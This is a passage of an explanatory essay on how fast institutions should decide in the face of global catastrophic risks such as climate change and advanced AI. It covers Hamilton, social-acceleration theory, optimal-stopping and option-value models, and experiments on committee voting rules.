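# Institutional Speed and Decision Quality in Responses to Global Catastrophic Risks

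## What speed and decision quality mean

Institutional speed is the pace at which parliaments, regulators, courts and treaty bodies notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out. A major law often takes years, while some of the dangers that laws address change in months or days. Some scholars of government argue that slow institutions let dangers grow until they are difficult or impossible to stop. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* argues that democracy "needs to adjust to high-speed or it will die". Other scholars argue that the slow parts of government are useful because they give legislators time to catch errors and give the people affected by a decision time to debate it and come to accept it.

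The dispute matters most for global catastrophic risks, which are events or processes that could seriously harm people worldwide. The two main cases here are climate change and advanced AI. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, while AI developers release more capable systems every few months. In both cases a mistake may be hard to undo, which is a reason both to act early and to avoid acting rashly.

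### Five stages of a response

Response time is the whole interval from the first sign of a danger to a measure that takes effect. The vote in parliament gets most of the attention, but it may take up very little of that interval. Take an invented case, a cheap industrial solvent that thins the ozone layer:

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring stations record odd readings; chemists trace them to the solvent | 30 |
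| Recognition | Ministers accept that they have a choice to make | 6 |
| Decision | Parliament debates a ban and passes it | 4 |
| Implementation | Factories switch to a substitute | 20 |
| Revision | Regulators find a harmful exemption and close it | 12, after the ban takes effect |

The response time is 60 months. Decision time, the part between recognising that a choice is needed and committing to one, takes up four of those months. If parliament had skipped the debate and voted in an afternoon, the response time would have fallen by less than 7%. A better monitoring network that cut detection time by a third would have saved ten months without shortening the debate. Response time doesn't include revision, because the ban is already in effect by then, but the speed of revision determines how long a mistake in the ban lasts.

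The share of time each stage takes differs from case to case, and in some treaty negotiations the decision is the slowest stage. The stages also affect one another, since cutting a month of debate can lead to several months of obstruction when the decision is carried out. Michael Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, notes that dictators can decide quickly because they need not consult many people, but may lack the legitimacy to get their orders followed effectively.

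### Three things people call decision quality

Calling a decision bad can mean that the decision-makers picked the wrong option, that they chose carelessly, or that things went badly afterwards. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Accuracy is the probability that the chosen option is the right one for the true state of the world. Soundness of process depends on whether the deciders gathered the evidence worth gathering, considered the serious alternatives and weighed the consequences of being wrong. The outcome is what happened, including the effects of luck. Decision quality in the strict sense is how good the choice was given what the deciders could know at the time, which is close to soundness.

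A sound decision can have low accuracy. Suppose officials estimate a 30% chance that a volcano will erupt this month. Evacuating the town below would cause 10 units of harm whether or not the volcano erupts, while an eruption with people still in town would cause 100. The expected harm of staying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 10 for leaving, so the officials should order the evacuation. That choice has an accuracy of only 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the volcano won't erupt and the evacuation will prove unnecessary. Keeping everyone at home would usually look right afterwards, even though its expected harm is three times as high.

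Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a fast decision that turned out well, or a slow one that turned out badly, is weak evidence for deciding quickly. With common decisions, such as those in medical triage, researchers can average out luck over thousands of cases. But nobody can rerun a century of warming to find out whether a climate policy was wise or lucky. For rare and very large risks, most of the evidence about decision quality has to come from how people decided and what they knew at the time.

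The soundness of a decision also depends on timing. Decision-makers have to judge whether a further study is worth waiting for, so a committee that waits for near-certainty while the damage mounts can improve its accuracy and still decide badly.

### Legitimacy

A sound decision can still fail if people refuse to accept it. Legitimacy is the acceptance of a decision as rightfully made, and it depends on who took part, how they decided and what the decision achieved. Political scientists often call these input, throughput and output. In his research proposal *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen links the legitimacy of liberal democracy to solving problems both democratically and effectively. Citizens confer power through inclusive and fair procedures under the rule of law, and in return they expect those in power to deal with collective problems.

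On this definition, neither camp in the dispute has sole claim to legitimacy. A government loses some legitimacy on participation and procedure if it skips consultation, and some on results if the flood defences fail while it consults everyone. The two losses may not be equal, and surveys and experiments can measure how citizens trade one against the other.

### Hamilton: a slow legislature and a fast executive

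The classical answer is to give speed and deliberation to different branches of government. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed US Constitution against critics who thought a single, vigorous president incompatible with a republic. He argued that one man acts with far more decisiveness, energy, secrecy and speed than any larger group. In the legislature, he thought, quick decisions are "oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties sometimes block good plans but often make members think again and restrain the excesses of a majority.

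Hamilton treats the branches differently because opposition in a legislature has to stop once a resolution passes and becomes law, whereas dissent in a divided executive can hamper a measure from start to finish. In terms of the five stages, he accepts delay in the decision to make it sounder, but wants speed in implementation, where he thinks delay has no benefit.

Hamilton thought that a single executive would be both quicker and easier to watch, and he gave great weight to accountability. A governor with a council, he argued, can always say that the council overruled him, and the council can say that it was too divided to do better, so voters cannot tell whom to punish. Later arguments for handing power to the executive in an emergency often repeat his claim about speed and leave out the one about accountability, though he counted "due responsibility" among the conditions of safety in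 a republic.

Hamilton offers little evidence for all this by modern standards. He concedes that little can be learned from the experience of other nations, mentions quarrels between Roman consuls and some scandalous appointments in New York, and otherwise relies on "reason and good sense". He also assumes that a law that took a long time to make will still suit conditions when it comes into force, which mattered less in 1788 than it does now.

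### Social acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has done most to shape the body of theory that challenges that assumption. In *Social Acceleration*, Rosa (2003) wrote of a "desynchronized high-speed society", one whose parts move at different paces. The political theorist William Scheuerman, in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), adopts Rosa's division of acceleration into three kinds. Technological acceleration covers faster transport, communication and production, and a faster succession of inventions. The acceleration of social change means that occupations and forms of organisation now change within a generation instead of from one generation to the next. The third kind is a faster pace of life, in which people fit more activities into a given time and sleep less than their predecessors did.

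In an interview, Rosa calls acceleration a structural requirement of modern capitalist societies, which need growth and innovation every year to keep their institutions going (Torres and Rosa 2021). He therefore does not think that people could stop it by preferring a quieter life. As a result, he thinks, the economy and technology change too fast for existing democratic institutions to steer. Rosa calls the resulting condition "frenetic standstill," which Bart Zantvoort explains as everything being in motion while nothing really changes.

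Scheuerman examines how this affects Hamilton's arrangement. On the traditional view, legislators write rules for the future, judges rule on the past and executives deal with the present. Legislators therefore depend most on foresight and lose most when events become harder to foresee. Constitution-makers are in an even worse position, because they write for an indefinite and presumably long future. Scheuerman argues that a high-speed environment favours ways of adapting a constitution that involve little popular participation. In a later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, he describes an imbalance between an executive meant to react quickly and legislatures and courts meant to deliberate. This imbalance can arise without anyone seizing power, because work shifts to the branch that can do it in time.

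Scheuerman says that technological acceleration is fairly easy to measure and that many studies document it. The explanation of what causes acceleration is weaker. Rosa describes a circle in which technology speeds up social change, social change speeds up daily life, and people short of time demand more time-saving technology. As van Kersbergen objects, this doesn't explain where the initial shortage of time comes from, and Rosa avoids saying which cause comes first, which makes the theory hard to test. In *When Is Democracy?* (2026), Marlon Barbehön and Mareike Gebhardt object that this literature treats time as clock and calendar time, although people partly construct political time by talking about progress, turning points or last chances. Their objection is fair for elections and campaigns but weaker for physical hazards, since carbon dioxide accumulates over calendar time regardless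 of how people talk about it.

### The dilemma, and a way around it

Van Kersbergen uses the theory to argue that democratic governments facing rapid change must either circumvent democratic procedure to decide faster or follow it and fail to solve problems in time. He expects either course to add to public disenchantment with democracy. He thinks governments face this choice in ordinary times as well as in emergencies, because the number of decisions rises while the time available for each one shrinks.

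Van Kersbergen gives examples of both options. In *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?*, Aarhus University's announcement of his research grant, he says that AI has sometimes leapt ahead before regulators began drafting laws. Writers on regulation call this wider tendency of technology to outrun the law the pacing problem. The announcement also cites the 140 executive orders that Donald Trump issued in his first 100 days, which reshaped major policies without input from Congress. Van Kersbergen does not conclude that speed is generally better, and he says that slowness is sometimes "deliberate and valuable".

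The dilemma is real only where democratic procedure causes the delay. In the solvent case, it took four months out of sixty, and the government could have saved far more time through better monitoring or faster factory conversion than by bypassing parliament. Van Kersbergen himself has looked for ways to avoid the dilemma. *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration* (Van Kersbergen and Vis, 2022) presents the quick move to digital administration in Denmark and the Netherlands as an attempt to find solutions that were both effective and democratic. However, Van Kersbergen and Vis chose the two countries as model cases, so the comparison cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Digital administration also helps governments deliver policies more than it helps them agree on policies.

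Saward disputes the premise that speed defeats democratic governments. States regulate some fast processes tolerably well, such as private companies' investment decisions, and handle some slow ones badly, such as population ageing and global warming. Whether a state can steer a process depends on the case, and Saward finds no general rule linking pace to loss of control. Politicians can also manage how fast they appear to act. A mayor may promise urgent action in public while consulting widely and carefully in private.

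Saward argues that democracies can design their institutions to set the pace of decisions. A legislature can require committees to examine a bill in detail, build in formal pauses for public comment or pilot projects, or put a law to a referendum after it has passed. Citizens' juries can consider specific proposals. Towns and self-governing associations can decide matters that now wait for the national government, and constitutions can protect some rights and values from hurried majorities. Saward also cites central banks, which can take a longer view than the electoral cycle allows, and Dennis Thompson's idea of a "Tribunate" to speak for future generations.

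Saward's argument answers the claim that democracy has one fixed and obsolete speed, but it offers less to someone worried about a fast-moving danger. Most of the devices on the list add time or protect it. The main ones that might save time, local and associational decisions, are poorly suited to worldwide risks because no town can control global emissions. Saward concedes that national governments struggle with warming, especially when they cannot act together. The article is also theoretical and does not test whether the designs produce better or timelier decisions. Sofia Näsström's *Is Democracy Fast or Slow?* (2025) reaches a similar position by another route, describing democracy as a political order that "hurries slowly" and combines prompt action with reflection.

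Much of this debate has relied on argument rather than data. In his research proposal, van Kersbergen calls the existing literature on acceleration and democracy "too theoretical and speculative" to inspire solid empirical research. The European Research Council has granted him 18.6 million Danish kroner for a five-year empirical project. His team plans to measure the pace of change from 2000 to 2024 in Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They will study whether laws become outdated sooner than they used to, and use surveys and laboratory experiments to find out when citizens and politicians would give up democratic procedure for a faster solution.

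Neither the project's Aarhus University page, *Slow-Motion Democracy*, nor its entry in the European Union's CORDIS research database, *Slow-motion democracy in a fast-moving world*, lists any findings yet. The team excludes crises such as wars and pandemics and studies everyday pressure on lawmaking, which van Kersbergen says includes the regulation of AI. Its results should therefore apply more directly to AI laws and other routine legislation than to decisions made in the hours or weeks after a catastrophe begins.

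## How long to deliberate: weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Anyone who can keep gathering evidence must decide when to stop as well as which option to choose. Statisticians have studied this stopping problem since the 1940s, mostly for a single decision-maker facing two possibilities. A parliament's decisions are much more complicated, but the results still help show which features of a danger should lengthen or shorten deliberation.

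### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In a traditional statistical test, the investigator fixes the number of observations in advance. Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides how much risk of each kind of wrong decision to tolerate, and those two risks set the threshold that the evidence has to pass.

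Suppose engineers think a dam is equally likely to be sound or failing, and they take one pressure reading a month. A failing dam gives a high reading 80% of the time and a sound dam 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each high reading multiplies the odds of failure by four and each low reading divides them by four. The engineers stop taking readings once one kind outnumbers the other by a set margin.

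| Margin required | Chance of a correct verdict | Average months taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |

A higher threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower, and the accuracy gained per month of delay falls steeply as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from a margin of one to a margin of two takes about two extra months and adds 14 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from three to four takes nearly as long but adds only about one percentage point.

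Stopping early when the evidence is clear also saves time without losing accuracy. If the engineers always took five readings and followed the majority, they would be right about 94% of the time, the same as if they stopped at a margin of two, but they would need five months instead of an average of 2.9. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for choices between two simple hypotheses, no test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes independent observations, however, and ten readings from one faulty gauge may be worth little more than one.

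Psychologists and neuroscientists use a continuous version of Wald's test, the drift-diffusion model, in which the balance of evidence drifts towards the right answer but fluctuates randomly because of noise. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2018) gives the formulas for an unbiased decider. With threshold θ and noise D, accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−θ/D)) and the average decision time is θ(1 − exp(−θ/D))/(1 + exp(−θ/D)). At high thresholds, the average time is close to θ and the chance of error is close to exp(−θ/D), so each extra unit of time cuts the remaining chance of error by roughly the same fraction. That fraction is smaller when the evidence is noisier.

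Nguyen and colleagues also find that, in a series of related decisions, decision-makers do best when they spend longer on the early ones and decide quickly towards the end, because evidence gathered for one decision helps inform the next.

### Why the threshold usually falls before a deadline

Wald's setting has no deadline, and the best threshold stays the same however long the decider has waited. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a deadline whose date the decider knows only as a probability distribution. They assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, a small loss c to each unit of time, and a loss d to missing the deadline. At every step, the decider compares the expected loss from choosing now with the expected loss from waiting for one more observation. Waiting adds c and the risk that the deadline arrives first. As that risk grows, weaker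 evidence is enough to justify choosing, and Frazier and Yu prove that the range of beliefs for which waiting is better narrows over time and finally disappears. At the last chance before a known deadline, the decider should take whichever option seems more likely to be right, even if the difference is slight.

The result depends on the deadline becoming more imminent as time passes. If the chance that it arrives next month is always 5%, waiting brings it no closer, so the threshold stays constant, though lower than it would be without a deadline. Missing the deadline must also be at least as bad as a blind guess, which is wrong half the time. Otherwise the decider may prefer to let it pass, and the range in which waiting is worthwhile can even widen. A ministry may be in that position if the funding round it misses reopens next year, but a government that misses the chance to contain an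 epidemic is not.

Sometimes the deadline for a decision depends on the fact being investigated. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employer interviewing a candidate who may accept another job. A strong candidate is likely to accept one sooner. Under the paper's general assumptions, the threshold for deciding need not move steadily in one direction. Fast-growing dangers are similar, because the faster they grow, the less time there is to measure their growth.

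The threshold can be worth lowering over time even without a deadline. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a decider who doesn't know how much better one option is than the other. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, the options are probably close in value, so choosing the wrong one matters little. The best threshold therefore shrinks towards zero, although it may rise for a while on the way. This reasoning holds for close calls but not for a danger that would be enormous if real, because the stakes stay just as high when the evidence is balanced.

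The same model predicts that quick decisions will on average be more accurate than slow ones, because clear cases resolve early and hard cases take longer. This is a selection effect. A decider forced to choose earlier would have less information and make more mistakes. So even if a parliament's fast laws turned out better than its slow ones, that alone wouldn't justify hurrying the slow ones. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that if the cost of delay can vary freely over time, almost any pattern of choices and decision times is consistent with optimal stopping. Someone who claims that an institution deliberates too long therefore needs an estimate of the cost of delay as well as the time it took.

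Decision-makers under time pressure can keep the same standard of proof. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reach a verdict sooner while keeping a fixed cap on the rate of false alarms. In its framework, a gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. With a 5% cap, the test rejects that hypothesis when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. The best bets depend on how the value of an answer declines with time, so a gambler facing a hard deadline should bet differently from one whose answer gradually loses value.

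### A simple model of the best time to decide

A formula with four quantities can bring the two costs together. Let c be the cost of delay per month, p the chance of error if the decider chooses at once, M the harm that an error would do, and k the rate at which deliberation removes error. The expected loss from deciding after t months is

L(t) = ct + pM·exp(−kt)

The first term is the harm done while people deliberate, and it grows steadily. The second is the expected harm from choosing wrongly, and it shrinks by the same proportion each month, as in the drift-diffusion model at high thresholds. Another month is worth taking as long as it removes more expected harm than it adds. The extra harm from delay is c per month, and the reduction in expected harm from error is kpM·exp(−kt) per month. Setting the two equal gives the best time:

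t* = (1/k)·ln(kpM/c), or zero if that is negative

The table uses p = 0.4 and M = 100, and all its numbers are illustrative. The last column shows the loss for an institution whose procedure takes six months for every problem.

| Cost of delay (c) | Learning rate (k) | Best time, months | Chance of error left | Total expected loss | Loss with a fixed six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
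| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 20% | 33.9 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 40.0 | 122.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 1% | 4.7 | 6.1 |

When each month of delay adds a loss of 1 (c = 1), six months of deliberation is about right. When c = 10, the decider should stop after about six weeks and accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong. When c is 20 or more, it is best to act at once. An institution that always deliberates for six months does very well when c = 1, but when c = 10 it loses 62, more than the 40 it would have lost by choosing immediately.

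The best deliberation time grows only with the logarithm of M, the harm from error. With k = 0.5, each doubling of M adds about 1.4 months, whether the harm goes from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If the cost of delay doubles as well, the best time doesn't change. The importance of a decision is therefore not enough to justify deliberating longer when the same danger also raises the cost of delay.

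In the last row, the decider learns faster. With c = 1, doubling k from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best deliberation time from 6 months to about 3.7, cuts the total loss from about 8 to 4.7, and halves the remaining chance of error. Speed and quality improve together, so the trade-off between them holds only for a given rate of learning. A government might raise that rate by hiring more analysts or collecting better data. It might also regulate the pace of the technology that creates the danger.

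Faster learning always lowers the total loss in this model when there is any deliberation, but it doesn't always shorten the best deliberation time. With c = 10, the best time stays at about 1.4 months when k doubles. With c = 20, it rises from zero to about three weeks, because learning is now fast enough for some deliberation to lower the total loss.

The same framework can handle an uncertain deadline. Suppose the opportunity to act has a 5% chance of disappearing each month, at a loss of 100. With the other numbers as in the first row, the best time to spend deliberating falls from 6 months to about 2.6. Officials who count only the harm they can already see, which is still 1 a month, would wait more than twice as long as they should.

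### Growing costs, exhausted evidence and reversible mistakes

The formula assumes that each month of delay costs the same. If the harm instead grows exponentially at rate g, as in an epidemic, the monthly cost is c·exp(gt) and the best time becomes ln(kpM/c)/(k + g). For the case in the first row, if the cost of delay doubles about every six weeks (g = 0.5), the best time falls from 6 months to 3, and the expected loss rises from 8 to about 16.

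Officials could easily underestimate this kind of growth at the start, because the loss in the first month is about 1.3 instead of 1. If they assume the monthly loss will stay constant and plan six months of deliberation, they lose 38 from the delay alone and 40 in total, at least as much as they would have lost by guessing on the first day.

Deliberation can also stop yielding information. The available studies may be finished, or the remaining doubt may concern something that only later events will reveal. Suppose that in the first case learning ends after three months, when the chance of error is still about 9%. The decider should choose then, for an expected loss of about 12. Waiting until month six would add 3 to the loss without reducing the chance of error. If a rule required officials to be 95% sure before acting, they could never act, because their confidence would stay at about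 91%.

Reversibility lowers M, the harm from an error. If a government can undo a mistake, M is the harm done before the correction plus the cost of correcting it. Suppose a bad rule does 2 units of harm a month, regulators take eight months to notice and repeal it, and repeal costs 4 units. M is then 20 instead of 100, and the best time in the first row falls from 6 months to about 2.8. If better monitoring and cheaper repeal reduced M to 5, the best course would be to act at once, with an expected loss of only 2. These reductions depend on the government actually correcting the mistake, so one that it could reverse in principle but won't should be treated as irreversible.

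### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Acting needlessly and failing to act are different errors, but a single figure for the harm of error combines them. Economists began to separate the two in the 1970s, while studying whether to develop wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours development too much when development is permanent and people may later learn more about the land's value.

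In a hypothetical example, flooding a valley for a reservoir is worth 12. Preserving the valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and a survey will reveal which. Preservation is worth 10 on average, so a planner who must make a final decision today should build. A planner who waits for the survey can preserve the valley if it is worth 20 and build if it is worth nothing, for an average of 16. Economists call the gain of 4 over building today quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is the better choice unless the delay itself causes a loss of more than 4.

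The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning, and it also depends on how that learning happens. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But some information, such as how firms will respond to a new rule, may become available only once the rule is in force. In such cases, decision-makers learn little by waiting, and a small trial may be more useful than a long inquiry.

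Option value can also favor early action when doing nothing risks irreversible harm. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) use a lake polluted by nutrients as their main example. After the inflow stops, algae can persist because the nutrients recycle through the sediment, and trout may never return if another species has taken their place. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was in no danger, they can let it resume, but if they wait until the lake passes a point of no return, later controls cannot bring the trout back. Early action therefore preserves the option of having a healthy lake. Fisher and Hanemann extend the analysis to cases where nobody knows when the critical period will come.

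Pollution can do irreversible damage, but policies to reduce it can also have irreversible costs, such as money spent on a treatment plant, which can't be recovered if the policy is later dropped. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998; journal version 2000) includes both in one model. Ordinary analysis misses both the "sunk benefit" of acting early to prevent irreversible damage and the value of waiting before committing to irreversible costs. These two effects work in opposite directions, and theory alone doesn't settle which is larger. Pindyck cites an earlier model by Charles Kolstad in which the prospect of faster learning favours lower emissions now if none of the policy's cost is sunk, but has an ambiguous effect if some of it is.

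A worked example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how closely balanced the costs of delay and error can be. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The policy's expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so a standard analysis recommends adopting it today. Pindyck compares this with waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage proves high.

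| Case | Cost of committing now ($bn) | Benefit of acting now ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: pollutant decays 2% a year | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Longer-lasting pollution: 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| 90% of the policy's cost recoverable | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Wider uncertainty: damage of $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

In the base case, waiting is better than adopting the policy immediately by only $87 million. Halving the decay rate makes immediate adoption the better choice, because the damage is then harder to undo. So does making most of the policy's cost recoverable, because adopting it then means giving up less.

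Most surprisingly, the last row shows that raising the worst case from $30 to $40 strengthens the case for waiting, as long as the best case falls by the same amount. Waiting is valuable only because it spares society from regretting the policy if the damage proves low, since society adopts the policy anyway if the damage proves high. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". For the same reason, in Pindyck's 1998 model, where a government can act at any time, uncertainty raises the level of damage that should trigger the policy from $16 to $32 a ton, and doubling the volatility raises it to about $60.

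Applying this principle to catastrophes would be a mistake, because the example assumes that harm rises in proportion to the stock of pollution and that a policy adopted in ten years still works in the bad case. If the bad case includes a collapse that later action cannot repair, it matters a great deal, and greater uncertainty can favour acting early. Pindyck also notes that the trigger rises steeply partly because the example treats the policy as all or nothing.

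The option of partial measures can change whether a government should act now or wait. In another version of the 2001 example, a government can choose how far to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. Waiting is slightly better if the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, but the government should begin now if it costs $1,000. This suggests deciding separately when to adopt each part of a policy. A government can take the cheap or recoverable steps early and keep studying the ones that commit it for decades.

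### Disagreement, legitimacy and unknown probabilities

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as harm. In the loss model, people who put the cost of delay at 1 should want six months of deliberation, while people who put it at 10 should want six weeks. They may accept the same forecasts and differ only because the delay falls on different people, or because they value the victims' losses differently. More study won't resolve this kind of disagreement. Deliberation may still help by leading people to change their goals or find a compromise, but k doesn't capture that benefit because it measures only the removal of error.

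Legitimacy is easier to add to the model, at least in theory. Suppose a hasty decision would meet resistance costing 20, and that consultation reduces this cost at the same rate as deliberation reduces error. With c = 10 and k = 0.5, the best time to decide rises from 1.4 months to 2.2. But the cost of resistance is hard to measure. Consultation may also fail to increase acceptance if people think the outcome was fixed beforehand, and the extra time would then be wasted.

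The most serious gap for global catastrophic risks is that perhaps nobody knows p, M, c or k with any confidence. Because the best time depends on the logarithm of M, moderate errors have a limited effect, and overestimating M by half adds less than a month when k is 0.5. But estimates of the harm from an unprecedented event can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and each factor of ten shifts the best time by 4.6 months at the same k.

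One response is to drop the probabilities and limit the worst possible regret, the shortfall from what the decider would have achieved by knowing the truth. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (2022) derives such a rule for choosing between two treatments. The decider stops when the average difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a fixed threshold. The rule needs repeated trials of both treatments but no initial guess about which is better. Medical researchers can often run those trials, but a government facing a danger that has never occurred usually cannot. It has to use rough ranges for the costs and check whether the same choice makes sense across them.

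The model also has a single decider, who can stop deliberating whenever further delay would do more harm than the errors it would prevent. In a legislature or a treaty conference, voting rules may require many people to agree before anyone can act, and those people may reach t* at different times or never.

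## How voting rules and veto players consume time

No committee member can end deliberation alone. Members may see the same evidence and still disagree about when it is strong enough to decide, because they want different things or because delay hurts some of them more than others. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) extends Wald's sequential test to such groups. At each date, members vote for one of two options or for collecting more information, which all of them see. The process ends when one option gets enough votes, which may be a simple majority, a supermajority or all of them.

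### How one impatient member can hurry a committee

Suppose three officials are deciding whether to license a drug. One leans towards approving it and one towards refusing it, but both would like more trial data. The third mostly wants to finish and will vote for whichever option the evidence slightly favours that day.

Under majority rule, two votes decide the outcome. The official who leans towards approval knows that if the next results disappoint, the impatient member will side with the other official and the committee will refuse the drug on little evidence. She can prevent that by voting to approve now, while the impatient member still agrees with her. The official who leans towards refusal faces the same problem in reverse. Each has less reason to wait because the other may not wait either.

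*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), one of two papers merged into the 2018 article, proves that under majority rule, one sufficiently impatient member is enough to create an equilibrium in which a committee of any size barely deliberates and chooses almost entirely on its initial beliefs. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no member can improve on by changing course alone. A slower equilibrium can also exist, since members who expect one another to take their time may do so. A member with little at stake has the same effect as an impatient one, because both care more about finishing than about which option wins.

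A very patient member has much less influence. The others have no reason to compete for a vote that will come only when the evidence is overwhelming, so they form a majority without that member. One such member can delay a committee indefinitely only under a unanimity rule.

### What a supermajority rule changes

If all three officials must agree, the impatient member can no longer form a winning coalition with only one of the others. In larger committees, each extra vote required allows for two more very impatient members without a collapse. A three-quarters rule is enough to prevent a collapse as long as fewer than half the members are very impatient. But too high a requirement lets very patient members stall. If a quarter of the committee is very impatient and another quarter very patient, Chan and Suen find that a requirement between five-eighths and three-quarters avoids both problems.

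They also give a numerical example with two patient factions and a few impatient swing voters. Converted into probabilities, its thresholds have the committee stop when it is about 71% sure under majority rule, even in the slower of the possible equilibria, and about 82% sure under a supermajority rule. A patient member with no leaning, deciding alone, would stop at about 78%. By that standard, the committee stops too early under majority rule and too late under the supermajority rule, though the supermajority rule comes closer to 78%.

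This argument for supermajorities depends on members differing in both their preferences and their patience. If they differ in only one, at least half of them prefer majority rule. Chan and colleagues find that more demanding rules, more patient members and more diverse preferences all lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, but the greater accuracy may not be worth the wait. *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that groups learn too little when any one member can end the inquiry and may learn too much when all must agree to end it.

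*Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv 2010), the other forerunner of the 2018 article, separates the rule for ending deliberation from the rule for choosing an option. Many committees do this by giving the chair one vote but more control over when the committee decides. In the 2018 model, all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity.

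When deliberation places little burden on members, the voting rule may hardly matter, because members who disagree keep talking until they all agree. Lizzeri and Yariv cite a study of 326 jury cases in Birmingham in 1975 and 1976, when English law allowed majority verdicts in criminal trials. Juries returned majority verdicts in only 15 cases. Some jurors may have joined a majority they couldn't defeat, though, so the low number of majority verdicts probably overstates how often deliberation persuaded everyone.

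### Committees in the laboratory

Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, tested voting rules on 254 participants at Princeton. Participants guessed which of two equally likely states, A or B, the computer had picked. A noisy signal gradually revealed the answer, and the screen showed the current probability of each state, so they didn't have to calculate it. A correct guess paid $2, and each minute of waiting cost 40 cents.

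Some participants decided alone, and others in groups of three under majority rule or unanimity. Everyone in a group saw the same signal and received the same payment. In half of the treatments, participants could stop at any moment. In the other half, they chose a waiting time in advance, and groups used the median of their members' choices under majority rule and the longest under unanimity. Each participant played 30 rounds under one set of rules and was paid for 20 of them, picked at random.

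| Who decided | Confidence when free to stop | Average wait (seconds) | Confidence with time fixed in advance | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 77% | 34 | 75% | 42 |
| Majority of three | 73% | 23 | 74% | 36 |
| All three | 82% | 47 | 76% | 40 |
| Theoretical optimum | 81% | 39 | 72% | 30 |

When groups were free to stop, those under unanimity waited twice as long as those under majority rule and were nine percentage points more confident when they decided. The voting rule should have made no difference, since the members of each group had identical interests.

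To find out why, Reshidi and colleagues assembled artificial groups from the people who had decided alone. The artificial unanimous groups behaved just like the real ones, so unanimity took longer simply because the group had to wait for its most demanding member. But real majority groups were hastier than the artificial ones, so being in one must have changed how people behaved. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that members hurried because people like to have a say, and only the first two matching votes count under majority rule. Members may also have hurried because they expected their partners to settle for weak evidence later.

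That expectation would have been justified, because participants lowered their standards as they waited. For someone deciding alone, a minute of waiting had about the same effect on the chance of stopping as an extra 4.5 percentage points of confidence. The decline was steepest under majority rule, where every five seconds of delay in the last 15 rounds lowered the confidence at which groups decided by almost one point. People accepted less evidence over time even though the evidence did not get worse. This was a mistake, because the best threshold was constant with a constant cost of waiting and no deadline. A long deliberation can therefore still end in a poorly supported decision.

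Unanimous groups that were free to stop earned the most, net of the cost of waiting. On a scale where an immediate guess earns 0.50 and perfect play earns 0.68, they earned 0.66 and majority groups earned 0.65. The published version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), also reports the advantage for unanimity. The advantage is narrow, since majority groups would have earned as much if waiting had cost roughly 15% more and everyone had behaved as they did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer unanimity for a danger that grows while a committee deliberates.

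The participants also had nothing to fight over, so the experiment couldn't test whether rival factions rush to win over an impatient member. Groups don't always hurry. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) argue in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, using theory and an experiment, that voters can be more willing to vote to gather information than their own willingness to pay for it would suggest.

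### When discussion fails to improve a vote

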